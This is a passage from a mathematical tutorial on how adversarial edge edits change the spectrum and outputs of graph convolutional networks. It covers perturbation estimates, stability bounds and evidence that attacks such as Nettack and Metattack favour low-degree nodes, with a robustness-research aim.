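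To see what happens to the nodes, apply the new S to the topic signal. Before the edit, the signal passed through unchanged. Now node 3 receives

$$\frac14 + \frac{2}{\sqrt{12}} - \frac14 = 0.577,$$

and its triangle-mates, nodes 1 and 2, receive 0.955. The other triangle has the same values with a minus sign. Of the 0.423 that node 3 loses, 0.25 is the new neighbour's opposing value and the rest comes from the smaller weights on node 3 and its old neighbours. After a second layer, node 3 is at 0.552 and its triangle-mates are at 0.804. If the classifier goes by the sign of the signal, no label flips.

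### When the estimate is poor

The formula assumes a small change, but the edit raised node 3's degree plus one from 3 to 4, an increase of a third. The same edit disturbs larger groups less. If we add one edge between two fully connected groups of ten nodes, the estimated fall is 0.0200 and the true fall is 0.0168, so the estimate is 19% too large, compared with 59% for the triangles.

The estimate also depends on which graph we start from. If we start from the joined triangles and delete the edge between them, the second eigenvalue rises by 0.140, back to 1, but the formula predicts a rise of only 0.085. In both directions, the formula extends the slope at the starting graph in a straight line, while the eigenvalue follows a curve.

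We can do better by using the exact matrix E. If x is the unit-length eigenvector of S, then xᵀEx estimates the change in μ without treating the change in degrees as small. For the topic signal it gives a fall of 0.171. The remaining error arises because the edit also changes the shape of the pattern. The second-order term of perturbation theory accounts for most of this:

$$\Delta\mu_i \approx x_i^\top E x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{(x_j^\top E x_i)^2}{\mu_i - \mu_j}.$$

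If other patterns share the eigenvalue μ_i, we first choose the patterns by the rule for repeated eigenvalues, then leave those others out of the sum. With this correction the estimate is 0.139, close to the true value of 0.140. The denominators also show where the method fails. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that the ordinary expansion breaks down when two eigenvalues coincide, and that it becomes unreliable when they are close unless E hardly mixes the two patterns.

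Symmetric graphs often have repeated eigenvalues. Lin and colleagues, whose attack SPAC searches for edits that move the eigenvalues, separate the repeated ones by adding a little random noise to the adjacency matrix. This makes the derivatives computable, but the eigenvectors used in them then depend on the noise, when they should depend on the edit. The fast version of SPAC also recomputes the exact eigenvalues every ten steps to keep errors from building up. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried periodic recomputation too and saw no benefit, so its value probably depends on the attack.

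### The same eigenvalues with a different filter

Four nodes form two pairs, with edges 1–2 and 3–4. Nodes 1 and 2 belong to one class and have the value +1, while nodes 3 and 4 belong to the other and have −1. Every node has one edge, so S replaces each node's value with the average of that value and its partner's. Partners have equal values, so S leaves the signal unchanged.

An attacker deletes both edges and adds 1–3 and 2–4. The new graph also consists of two pairs, so its eigenvalues are still 1, 1, 0 and 0. But each node is now paired with one from the other class, so each average is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and one layer erases all the information about the classes.

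The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a signal. For this edit, the operator norm of E is 1, because E turns the class signal into its negative and no larger value is possible when all the eigenvalues of both filters lie between 0 and 1. The edit changes which signals count as smooth but leaves the response curve 1 − λ unchanged. The new filter passes in full the signal (1, −1, 1, −1), which the old filter removed.

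The first-order formula does detect this edit if we follow each pattern separately. Its estimates for the four edge flips add up to −1 for the class signal, whose eigenvalue falls from 1 to 0, and +1 for (1, −1, 1, −1), whose eigenvalue rises from 0 to 1. These totals are exact because the two filters share a set of eigenvectors. We can't see this exchange if we look only at the sorted eigenvalues.

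The same thing can happen in a real graph. Suppose a genetics paper and a robotics paper in Cora each have three links, with no link between them and no neighbour in common. An attacker can swap their neighbours with six deletions and six insertions. Every degree and eigenvalue stays the same, but each paper now gets its evidence from the wrong field. A single edge flip always changes at least one eigenvalue, because the eigenvalues of S add up to the sum of 1/(d_i+1) over all nodes, and any single flip changes that sum.

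Whether a measure of change should ignore such a swap depends on what the nodes represent. Kenlay and colleagues point out that in a polygon mesh, which describes a 3D shape, the node numbering is arbitrary, so the measure should ignore it. In a social network, each node is a particular user, so its label should stay fixed. Cora is like the social network because each paper keeps its own words and topic when its links change.

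### Spectral distance is only a lower bound

Lin and colleagues measure damage to the filter by spectral distance, the Euclidean distance between the sorted Laplacian eigenvalues of the two graphs. The Hoffman–Wielandt inequality relates this distance to the change in the Laplacian itself:

$$\sum_i (\lambda_i - \lambda_i')^2 \le \lVert L' - L\rVert_F^2 .$$

The right side is the square of the Frobenius norm, which is the sum of all the squared entries. With self-loops, L′ − L = −E, so the norm is the same for E. *3D Shape Registration Using Spectral Graph Embedding and Probabilistic Matching* (2021) gives a proof for real symmetric matrices. The main step is to expand the right side in terms of the unit-length eigenvectors x_i of the old Laplacian and x′_j of the new one:

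$$\lVert L'-L\rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j'^2 - 2\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda_j'\,(x_i\cdot x_j')^2 .$$

Only the double sum depends on the eigenvectors. The squared dot products add up to 1 in every row and every column, so the double sum is largest when the old and new eigenvalues are paired in order, from smallest to largest. The right side then equals the squared spectral distance. Any other arrangement of the eigenvectors makes the change in the Laplacian larger.

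So a large spectral distance guarantees a large change in the Laplacian, while a small distance guarantees nothing. The usual application of the inequality runs the other way. *An Exposition on Wigner's Semicircular Law* (2019), for instance, uses it to show that a small change in a matrix can move its eigenvalues only slightly. The two examples compare as follows, with self-loops included:

| | Joined triangles | Rewired pairs |
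|---|---|---|
| Edge flips | 1 | 4 |
| Spectral distance | 0.291 | 0 |
| Frobenius norm of E | 0.394 | 1.414 |
| Operator norm of E | 0.345 | 1 |
| Size of the class signal after one layer | 0.955 or 0.577 | 0 |

For the triangles, the squared Frobenius norm is 0.155, with 0.085 from the eigenvalues and 0.070 from the eigenvectors. For the rewired pairs, it comes entirely from the eigenvectors, so a ranking by spectral distance would put that edit last, even though it erases every node's class.

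Even a large spectral distance doesn't show which signals are damaged. In the joined triangles, 77% of the squared distance comes from patterns that had μ = 0 and carried no information about the topic. The Frobenius norm also sums changes over the whole graph, so a large value may mean severe damage at a few nodes or slight damage at many. Because Lin and colleagues' Laplacian has no self-loops, their distance is not an exact bound on the change in S.

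The inequality also helps in judging how accurate the first-order formula is. Bojchevski and Günnemann compared the formula's estimates with the exact eigenvalues for 5,000 random flips in their version of Cora, which has 2,810 nodes. The errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues, but a single flip hardly moves most eigenvalues anyway. Suppose the flip adds an edge between two nodes with three links each, whose neighbours also have three. Without self-loops, the Frobenius norm of the change is 0.39, so the eigenvalues move by at most 0.39/√2810, or about 0.007, on average. Predicting no change at all would therefore give an average error no larger than that.

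A more useful test is whether the formula can pick out the harmful edits. For 20,000 candidate flips, Bojchevski and Günnemann compared DeepWalk's actual loss with the loss computed from the estimated eigenvalues and found a correlation of 0.90, against only 0.11 for a gradient-based estimate. The formula therefore seems good enough for ranking edits against DeepWalk, whose loss combines many eigenvalues. This does not show that it would rank edits equally well by their effect on a GCN's labels.

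### How far the eigenvectors turn

Eigenvalues carry no information about individual nodes. When Bojchevski and Günnemann wanted to attack a particular node, they had to estimate the change in the eigenvectors too. This took minutes, compared with seconds for the eigenvalues. To first order, the change in an eigenvector of S is

$$\Delta x_i \approx \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{x_j^\top E x_i}{\mu_i - \mu_j}\,x_j .$$

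The edit mixes some of every other pattern x_j into x_i. The amount of each depends on how strongly E connects it to x_i, divided by the gap between their eigenvalues. If the gap is tiny, even a slight edit can rotate the eigenvector x_i by a large angle.

The Davis–Kahan theorem turns this into a guarantee that holds for changes of any size. The classical version uses gaps between the old eigenvalues and the new ones, so we would need to know the new eigenvalues before applying it. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that needs only the old ones. If θ is the angle between an old eigenvector and the new eigenvector at the same place in the sorted list, then

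$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\,\lVert E\rVert_{\text{op}}}{\text{gap to the nearest other eigenvalue}} .$$

For the separate triangles, the gap at μ = 1 is zero, so the theorem can't limit how far a single eigenvector turns. But it also applies to groups of eigenvectors. The two patterns with μ = 1 span a plane, and its eigenvalue is 1 away from the next one. Two planes in a larger space can differ by two angles, and the theorem limits the square root of the sum of their squared sines to 0.79. The actual value is 0.19. The topic pattern turns by about 10 degrees, and its values at nodes 3 and 4 shrink relative to the others.

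An appendix to *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* approximates an attacked matrix by updating the eigenvalues but keeping the old eigenvectors, so it ignores how the edit turns them. For the joined triangles, this approximation would shrink the topic signal to 0.860 at every node, even with the exact new eigenvalue. The signal actually falls to 0.577 at the two nodes with the new edge and only to 0.955 at the other four. The approximation gets the general size of the damage about right but spreads it evenly, which is a serious error for predicting which node will get the wrong label.

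Lin and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of SPAC. It changes the eigenvalues without controlling the eigenvectors, which they say are also important to the filter.

### Why the filter can stay stable when the eigenvectors turn

Suppose two patterns have eigenvalues 0.81 and 0.80, and an edit changes the part of the matrix that acts on them as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0\\ 0 & 0.80\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.805 & 0.005\\ 0.005 & 0.805\end{pmatrix}.$$

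The eigenvalues are still 0.81 and 0.80, but both eigenvectors have turned by 45 degrees. The Davis–Kahan bound is 1.41, which is uninformative because a sine can't exceed 1. Yet the operator norm of the change in S is only 0.007, and for the two-layer filter S² it is 0.011. The filter multiplies the two patterns by nearly the same number, so turning them within their shared plane barely changes it.

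An exact identity shows why this holds in general. Let x_i be an old eigenvector with eigenvalue μ_i and x′_j a new one with eigenvalue μ′_j. Since x_iᵀS = μ_i x_iᵀ and S′x′_j = μ′_j x′_j, we have

$$x_i^\top E\,x_j' = (\mu_j' - \mu_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_j').$$

The same reasoning works for any filter that applies a function h to the eigenvalues of S, such as h(μ) = μ² for two layers without a ReLU. Dividing one equation by the other gives

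$$x_i^\top\big(h(S')-h(S)\big)x_j' = \frac{h(\mu_j')-h(\mu_i)}{\mu_j'-\mu_i}\;x_i^\top E\,x_j' .$$

The denominator is still the small eigenvalue gap that makes the eigenvectors unstable, but the numerator is now the difference in the filter's responses. When the eigenvalues are close, the responses are close too, and the ratio is roughly the slope of h. For h(μ) = μ², the ratio is μ_i + μ′_j, which is at most 2, however close the eigenvalues are.

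Levie, Isufi and Kutyniok (2019), in *On the Transferability of Spectral Graph Filters*, use this kind of stability to argue that spectral filters can be stable even when eigenvectors are not, contrary to what they call a common misconception. They agree that a small edit can change the eigenvectors a lot, but this is a problem mainly for filters that assign each eigenvector a separate multiplier by its position in the list. If such a filter kept the pattern at 0.81 and removed the one at 0.80, the edit in the example would change the filter by 0.707, a hundred times the change in the matrix. A polynomial filter gives close eigenvalues similar multipliers, and the number of layers and the coefficients limit how steep its response can be.

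Stability in this sense means that a small E produces a small change in the filter. When E is large, the change can be large too, as with the rewired pairs, where the class signal moved from an eigenvalue of 1 to an eigenvalue of 0. In that case the two-layer filter changes as much as the one-layer filter, since 1² − 0² is still 1. The effect of an eigenvector's turn therefore depends on the responses of the patterns it mixes. It barely changes the output if those responses are 0.81 and 0.80, but it can erase a class if they are 1 and 0.

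## How to bound the change in the output

Tracking every eigenvector through an edit is slow, and Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers that an attacker could link or unlink. A stability bound avoids computing the eigenvectors by using the size of the change in S to limit how far the output can move for any signal. The bounds also suggest that edits at nodes with few links change the filter most, which we can check against real attacks.

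### From the change in S to the change in the filter

Write ‖E‖ for the operator norm of E = S′ − S, and write a polynomial filter in powers of S:

$$g(S) = \theta_0 I + \theta_1 S + \dots + \theta_K S^K .$$

In their 2020 paper on edge rewiring, Kenlay and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert g(S') - g(S)\rVert \;\le\; \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,|\theta_k|\Big)\,\lVert E\rVert .$$

The output for a signal x then changes by at most the right side times the length of x. The bound assumes that the coefficients θ_k stay fixed, so it covers evasion but not poisoning.

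The proof starts with a single power of S, for which Levie and colleagues supply the main step:

$$S'^k - S^k = S'^{\,k-1}(S'-S) + (S'^{\,k-1}-S^{k-1})\,S .$$

Multiplying out the right side confirms this, because the two S′ᵏ⁻¹S terms cancel. All the eigenvalues of S and S′ lie between −1 and 1, so neither matrix can lengthen a signal. The norm of S′ᵏ⁻¹(S′ − S) is therefore at most ‖E‖, and the other term is no larger than the change in the (k−1)th power. Going from the (k−1)th power to the kth adds at most ‖E‖ to the change, so the kth power changes by at most k‖E‖. Multiplying k‖E‖ by |θ_k| and summing over k gives the bound. The θ₀ term is zero because the identity matrix doesn't change.

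For Nettack's surrogate, which uses S², the sum is 2. For the two joined triangles, ‖E‖ is 0.345, so the bound on the change in S² is 0.690. The exact change is 0.318, less than half the bound and also less than the change in a single layer. The factor k is the slope of μᵏ at μ = 1, where it is steepest, so the bound can be nearly exact only if the edit acts mainly on patterns with eigenvalues close to 1 or −1. In the triangles, most of E acts on patterns that had μ = 0 before the edit.

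### Rewiring without changing any degree

We next bound ‖E‖ by something we can compute from the graph. Kenlay and colleagues begin with double edge rewiring, which deletes the edges u–v and u′–v′ and adds u–u′ and v–v′. Every node keeps the same number of links, so the weights on the surviving edges and self-loops don't change, and E has non-zero entries only where an edge was deleted or added.

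The operator norm of a symmetric matrix is never larger than its largest row sum, counting every entry as positive. Let γ be the weight of the self-loops, which is 1 for a GCN and 0 for a network without them. The row sum for node u is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u+\gamma}}\left(\sum_{v\ \text{lost}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v+\gamma}}+\sum_{v\ \text{gained}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v+\gamma}}\right).$$

Let R_u be the number of rewirings that involve u. Each one takes away a neighbour and supplies another, so both sums have R_u terms. If δ_u is the smallest degree among all the neighbours that u loses or gains, replacing every d_v with δ_u can only make the sums larger. This gives

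$$\lVert E\rVert \;\le\; \max_u \frac{2R_u}{\sqrt{(d_u+\gamma)(\delta_u+\gamma)}} .$$

One rewiring gives a bound of 0.4 among papers with four links each, and 0.095 among papers with 20 links each. Concentrating edits on one node raises R_u. If a paper with 20 links swaps ten of its neighbours and one of the neighbours involved has a single link, the bound is 3.09, which is useless because ‖E‖ can't exceed 2. A filter is therefore safest when the rewiring is spread out and involves only well-connected nodes. A larger γ also helps, because a node then relies more on its own features.

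For the two pairs that an attacker rewired to erase the classes, every degree is 1 and the bound is 2/√(2·2) = 1, which equals ‖E‖. The bound is looser for the genetics and robotics papers that swap all three neighbours. If those neighbours also have three links each, the bound is 1.5 and the true norm is 0.866. The row sums are exact here, so the whole gap comes from using a row sum in place of the operator norm.

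Changing edges at low-degree nodes can make ‖E‖ itself large, not just its upper bound. Kenlay and colleagues point out that ‖E‖ is at least as large as the largest entry of E in magnitude. If an attacker deletes an edge between two nodes that have no other links, an entry of 1/2 becomes zero, so ‖E‖ is at least 1/2.

### Any additions and deletions

Most attacks do change degrees. In their 2021 paper, Kenlay and colleagues cover this case by bounding the separate sums for deleted, added and surviving edges, in that order and without self-loops:

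$$\lVert E\rVert \le \max_u\left\{\frac{\Delta_u^-}{\sqrt{d_u\delta_u}}+\frac{\Delta_u^+}{\sqrt{d'_u\delta'_u}}+\frac{\alpha_u}{1-\alpha_u}\cdot\frac{d_u-\Delta_u^-}{\sqrt{d_u\delta_u}}\right\}.$$

Node u loses Δ⁻ edges and gains Δ⁺. Its degree is d_u before the edits and d′_u after them. δ_u and δ′_u now denote the smallest degree among all its neighbours before and after the edits. α_u is the largest change in degree, as a share of the old degree, among u and its neighbours.

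The term for surviving edges is the loosest. Suppose an attacker links two papers that, like all their neighbours, already have three links each. The added edge contributes 0.289 to the bound and the surviving edges contribute 0.5, for a total of 0.789. The weights on the surviving edges actually change by only 0.134 in total, and the true norm is 0.272.

The proof also assumes that α_u is below 1 and that every node keeps at least one link. The bound therefore doesn't apply when an edit doubles a node's degree, as a single false edge does to a paper with one link, and such nodes are among those for which a bound would be most useful.

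To test the bound, Kenlay and colleagues generated graphs of 100 nodes from six random models and edited 10% of the edges in six ways, repeating each experiment 100 times. They used a fixed low-pass filter for removing noise, 1/(1 + λ), rather than a GCN. The largest row sum of E had a correlation of 0.90 with ‖E‖. The full bound was nearly exact in some rewiring experiments but loose on graphs with a few hubs and many poorly connected nodes.

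The experiments support the advice about degree and spread better than they support the numbers. An adversarial search changed the filter most, and a greedy strategy designed to keep the row sums small changed it least. On graphs with hubs, the adversarial search tended to pick low-degree nodes, while the greedy strategy edited the hubs. On graphs where every node has three links, degree can't guide the choice, and the adversarial search tended to add edges that share a node. However, the greedy strategy gave the smallest change in the filter's output only on graphs whose degrees vary a lot. None of these experiments involved labels.

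### Adding layers

For a GCN with ReLUs, the 2020 paper by Kenlay and colleagues extends the argument layer by layer. Suppose that every layer has p features and that each column of X has length one. With L layers and fixed weight matrices W₁, …, W_L, the final representations satisfy

$$\lVert H'_L - H_L\rVert_F \;\le\; \sqrt{p}\;L\,\lVert E\rVert\prod_{l=1}^{L}\lVert W_l\rVert .$$

A ReLU can't widen the gap between two inputs, so it drops out of the calculation. A layer's output then differs for two reasons: the layer mixes with S′ instead of S, and its input has already changed. The new mixing adds one share of ‖E‖, and the inherited difference passes through without growing except by the factor ‖W_l‖. After L layers there are L equal shares. (The proposition as printed has L under the square root, but the proof gives the version above.)

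With fixed weights and features, the final representations have a total size of at most √p times the product of the weight norms, whatever the graph, so two sets of them can never differ by more than twice that. The stability bound improves on this trivial bound only if L‖E‖ is less than 2. For example, linking two papers that have three links each, and whose neighbours also have three, gives ‖E‖ = 0.258 with self-loops. For this single added edge, the stability bound is about a quarter of the trivial bound in a two-layer GCN and slightly larger than it in an eight-layer GCN.

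Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, make this comparison for two other designs. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up neighbours' features without dividing by degree. If it gives a node's own features a weight of one, its stability bound is tighter than the trivial one exactly when the norm of the change in the adjacency matrix is below 2q/L, where q is the largest degree plus one. On Cora, where the largest degree is 168, this condition holds for at least 26 layers in every test they ran. On MUTAG, a set of small molecules in which no atom has more than three links, the condition fails at eight layers. For the graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, their bound is never tighter than the trivial one.

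High degree helps the GIN here mainly because it makes the trivial bound weak. Gany and colleagues note that a bound can beat the trivial one without being tight. They also found that a change designed to do harm need not be large. When they deleted 10% of Cora's edges, the norm of the change was 3.77 for edges chosen by an attack called PR-BCD, 4.23 for random edges and 9.20 for edges in the graph's densest core. Without division by degree, edges between hubs dominate the norm, so these figures don't carry over to S. Still, ranking edits by the size of the change in a matrix can put the attack last.

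### Relative changes and graphs of the same space

Other stability results measure the change in the graph differently. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, write the new matrix as S + QS + SQ, so that the change at each edge is relative to the weights around it. They first renumber the nodes to make the two graphs match as closely as possible. If ‖Q‖ is at most ε, the filter changes by at most

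$$2C\,(1+m\sqrt{n})\,\varepsilon$$

plus terms of order ε². C limits how steep the filter's response may be, with stricter limits at large eigenvalues. The number m measures how badly the eigenvectors of Q and S are out of line, and it never exceeds 8. With Cora's 2,708 nodes, the factor in brackets could be as large as 417. For a network with L layers and F features in each, the bound grows further by L·Fᴸ⁻¹, which is 32 for two layers of 16 features and 16,384 for four.

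This is a poor fit for attacks on a citation network, and Gama and colleagues say they study errors in the graph and changes over time, not crafted attacks. One problem is the renumbering. Exchanging the numbers of nodes 2 and 3 turns the original pairs into the rewired pairs, so the measured change is zero even though the edit wipes out every node's class.

Gama and colleagues can remove the factor containing √n only when Q is almost a multiple of the identity matrix. In *Transferability of Spectral Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Levie, Huang and colleagues (2019) object that this condition allows little more than scaling all the edge weights by the same number. The objection is serious here because scaling can't add an edge.

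Their own approach treats two graphs as samples of one underlying space, just as two meshes can represent the same surface. The graphs may differ in size and in most of their edges. The filter's error is then at most the Laplacian's error plus the error from sampling and reconstructing a signal. They suggest that even a citation network might be a sample of some hypothetical space in which nearby papers are likely to cite each other. That could explain why a GCN can handle an ordinary change in the data, such as a new batch of papers. But an attacker chooses a false link between genetics and robotics because it doesn't fit such a space, so the result gives little protection against it.

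All these bounds hold even for the worst possible signal. Average-case bounds use the statistics of the features instead, for example in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) and *Stability Analysis of Signed Graphs under Structural Perturbations* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026).

### One false edge that flips a label

Suppose a paper's own feature is 0, so that it carries no information about the class. Its only neighbour belongs to the same class, has the value +1 and has nine links. After one layer, the paper's output is 1/√(2·10) = 0.224, and the classifier goes by the sign. An attacker now links the paper to one from the wrong class, with the value −1. The paper has two links after the edit, so its output becomes

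$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3\cdot 10}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{3\,(d+1)}},$$

where d is the new neighbour's degree, counting the false edge.

| Edit | Weight of the false edge | Output | Label | Actual change | Change the row sum allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +0.224 | Correct | – | – |
| New neighbour ends with 2 links | 0.333 | −0.151 | Wrong | 0.374 | 0.541 |
| New neighbour ends with 20 links | 0.126 | +0.057 | Correct | 0.167 | 0.334 |

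The node gets the wrong label whenever the wrong neighbour ends up with fewer than nine links, because that neighbour then has a larger weight than the correct one. The two neighbours are equally strong evidence, so the label depends only on their degrees.

The last column of the table gives an upper bound on the change in this node's output. If all features lie between −1 and 1, the output can't change by more than the sum of the absolute changes in the node's row of S. A change of less than 0.224 can't flip the label, so a bound below 0.224 would prove the edit harmless. Neither edit has a bound that low, although one of them is harmless. For the bound to fall below 0.224, the new neighbour would need more than 1,300 links, far more than any paper in Cora has.

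Failing to certify an edit is therefore not evidence that it does damage. The bound has to hold for every signal, so it is loose for most of them. Here, the row sum includes the 0.167 drop in the paper's weight on itself, because it has to allow for a paper whose own feature is 1 or −1. This paper's own feature is 0, so the drop doesn't affect its output. Without that term, the sums are 0.374 and 0.167, which are the exact changes.

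Bounds for the whole graph are less useful for certifying single nodes. A signal of 1 or −1 on each of Cora's papers has length 52. Even if ‖E‖ were 0.01, the bound would allow a change of length 0.52, and most of that change could fall on one paper without violating the bound.

### Which nodes attackers connect to

Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) show in *Structack* that, in a linear GCN, a neighbour's influence on a node contains the factor 1/√(d_u d_w), where d_u and d_w are the degrees of the node and its neighbour. To test whether degree matters in a trained GCN, they sorted the nodes of each of five graphs into ten equal groups by degree, added edges between random pairs from two chosen groups until the graph had 5% more edges, and trained a GCN on the result. Edges between low-degree nodes lowered accuracy most. In a separate test, edges between distant nodes did more harm than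 those between close nodes, probably because distant nodes more often belong to different classes.

This is good evidence that degree matters in itself, since no attack algorithm chose the edges. But it is a poisoning experiment, so some of the damage may come from the retrained weights. A link between two poorly connected papers also changes a large share of the evidence about both, so one edit gives the attacker two chances to cause an error.

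In *GUARD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran three gradient-based attacks on individual nodes in Cora and Pubmed and counted which nodes the attacks linked to their targets. Most of the nodes picked most often had a degree of 2 or less. In Pubmed, 63% of all nodes have a degree that low, so even random choices would mostly be low-degree nodes. The figure is only 36% in their version of Cora, which makes Cora better evidence that the attacks disproportionately pick low-degree nodes.

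Low degree only partly explains which nodes the attacks choose. On Cora, the 50 nodes chosen most often accounted for almost 90% of the choices, although about 900 nodes have a degree of 2 or less. Li and colleagues explain this with the gradient for a one-layer GCN. The part of the gradient that varies with the possible new neighbour v is a class score divided by √d_v, so the best choice has few links and features that point strongly to a wrong class.

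Their defence provides a rough test of this. It selects suspect nodes and deletes any edges between them and the target. Under an attack called SGA, an undefended GCN classified 13.8% of the targets in Cora correctly. Accuracy rose to 38.7% when the suspects were the 200 nodes with the lowest degrees, and to 81.7% when they were 200 nodes chosen by degree and class score together. On Pubmed, treating the 500 nodes with the lowest degrees as suspects gave no protection, leaving accuracy at 4.0%, compared with 77.6% for the combined score. This isn't surprising, because Pubmed has over 12,000 nodes with a degree of 2 or less.

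*DeepInsight* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2021) reports that Nettack and Metattack also tend to add links to low-degree nodes on citation networks. It examines only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often a link to a low-degree node fails. On PolBlogs, which is much denser and has few low-degree nodes, Nettack instead tended to give the target more neighbours in common with other nodes.

Other measurements disagree, including Zügner and Günnemann's for Metattack, which showed no clear pattern in degree. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared edges attacked by Metattack and Nettack with original edges on ten structural measures, including degree, and found that the attacked edges generally had higher values. The largest differences were in measures of how central an edge or node is. The studies may disagree partly because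 they average different things. An attacked edge has two ends, so an average over both can hide a poorly connected new neighbour if the target is well connected.

The evidence that attackers concentrate their edits is more consistent, but it has more than one explanation. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) found that Metattack flips a much higher proportion of the edges near labelled training nodes than its overall budget would suggest. Metattack works by corrupting training, which could explain this concentration independently of ‖E‖. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) found that attacked edges also clustered together, and often shared endpoints, in attacks on networks that classify whole graphs.

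How much attacks favour low-degree nodes also depends on the network under attack. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) examined adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Attacks on overall accuracy tended to use nodes of below-average degree. Attacks on single nodes used nodes of higher degree, perhaps because of how the researchers selected the targets. Against SVD-GCN, a defence that keeps only the strongest eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix, the attacks connected nodes of very high degree, most likely because hubs dominate those eigenvectors. Low-degree nodes are weak points in a GCN largely because S divides by the square roots of the degrees, so a defence that changes the filter can move the weak points to other nodes.

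## How to check which frequencies an attack disturbs

Several researchers have compared a graph's spectrum before and after an attack, and their results seem to conflict. *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, 2020) reported that Nettack mainly changes the small singular values of the adjacency matrix. A year later, *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* argued that low frequencies withstand edits better than high ones, but only inside a "robust interval". *Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that Metattack changes the middle frequencies least. Small singular values correspond to middle frequencies, so Entezari and colleagues saw the largest changes where Huang and colleagues saw the smallest. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers measured change.

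### Choosing a matrix and a scale

The basic method is to compute the eigenvalues before and after the attack, sort both lists and subtract. For a GCN the natural matrix is S, but most published measurements use either the adjacency matrix A or N, the normalised matrix without self-loops. Sorting can hide an exchange between patterns, as it did for the rewired pairs, so it also helps to compute xᵀEx for each old eigenvector x.

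Relative changes are hard to interpret because they depend on whether you measure μ or λ. When a new edge joined the two triangles, the topic signal's μ fell from 1 to 0.860, a drop of 14%, while its frequency λ rose from 0 to 0.140, an infinite relative increase. For the pattern whose μ rose from 0 to 0.167, the relative change is infinite in μ and 17% in λ. Absolute changes avoid this problem, since μ and λ always move by the same amount. *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* also prefers absolute changes, because they determine how much a matrix rebuilt from its eigenvalues would change. A logarithmic axis shows relative changes, so it exaggerates changes in small values.

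### What random edits would do

An attack might disturb some frequencies more than others simply because it adds edges. To find out, we need to compare it with random edits that have the same budget. We can use the first-order estimate for an added edge, 2a_u a_v − μ(a_u² + a_v²), to calculate the effect of random edits on a graph where every node has d links, leaving out self-loops.

Summed over the edges that the graph already has, the estimate is zero for every pattern, because raising all the edge weights by the same percentage leaves N unchanged. The sum over unlinked pairs therefore equals the sum over all pairs. For every pattern except the constant one, we can choose eigenvectors whose values add up to zero, and the sum over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs is then

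$$-\frac{1+(n-1)\mu}{d}.$$

Dividing by the number of unlinked pairs gives the average effect of adding one random edge. On a large sparse graph with m edges, this average is about −μ/m.

Adding 5% more edges at random therefore moves each μ about 5% closer to zero. A μ of 0.9 falls by 0.045, one of −0.9 rises by 0.045, and one of 0.1 falls by only 0.005. Random insertions thus move the middle of the spectrum least in absolute terms, even when no attacker chooses the edges. These figures are first-order averages, so a single edge can have a much larger or smaller effect, and a graph with uneven degrees will depart from them.

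A fair control should make the same number of random insertions and deletions as the attack. For an attack on a single node, the random edits should be made at the same node. They should also involve nodes of similar degree to those in the attack, since edits at low-degree nodes tend to change S more. The experimenter should repeat the random edits many times to see how much the result varies. If the attack's changes fall within that range, they aren't evidence that the attacker's choice of edges mattered.

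Controls of this kind are rare. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* includes random edits at the same 10% budget as Metattack, but it compares the edges' structural properties, such as centrality, rather than the spectrum.

### Nettack and the small singular values

Entezari and colleagues plotted the singular values of the adjacency matrix before and after one Nettack attack on a single node. The two curves nearly coincided for the large values and separated for the small ones. They saw the same pattern after several attacks and in the feature matrix. They attributed this to Nettack touching few nodes, which leaves a weaker trace than the graph's regular structure.

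They made this more precise for a direct attack. If a target has three links, Nettack may make five edits, all at the target. The change in A then forms a star with five points, and its largest singular value is √5, or about 2.24. They reasoned that if the tenth-largest singular value of A is bigger than this, a copy of A that keeps only its ten largest components should leave out the attack. On Citeseer, they estimated that only about 0.13% of nodes have enough links for this to fail.

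When an attack's changes are added to a graph's matrix, the singular values of the sum are the two sets combined only if the attack's patterns don't overlap with the graph's. For the adjacency matrix A, adding an edge between nodes u and v changes an eigenvalue by 2x_u x_v to first order, where x is the unit-length eigenvector. An edge between two nodes with large entries in the leading eigenvector therefore raises the largest singular value.

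Network researchers call those entries eigenvector centrality. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* found that attacked edges had notably higher eigenvector centrality, on average, than original edges. This is some reason to doubt that attacks leave the large singular values unchanged, but an average over edges can't show how far any singular value moved.

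The plot's logarithmic axis also exaggerates changes in small singular values. If one singular value rises from 10 to 10.05 and another from 0.05 to 0.10, both change by 0.05, but on a log axis the first hardly seems to move while the second jumps. Values nearer zero can jump even further. Entezari and colleagues also report no random-edit control, so we can't tell whether Nettack's pattern differs from that of five arbitrary edits at the same node.

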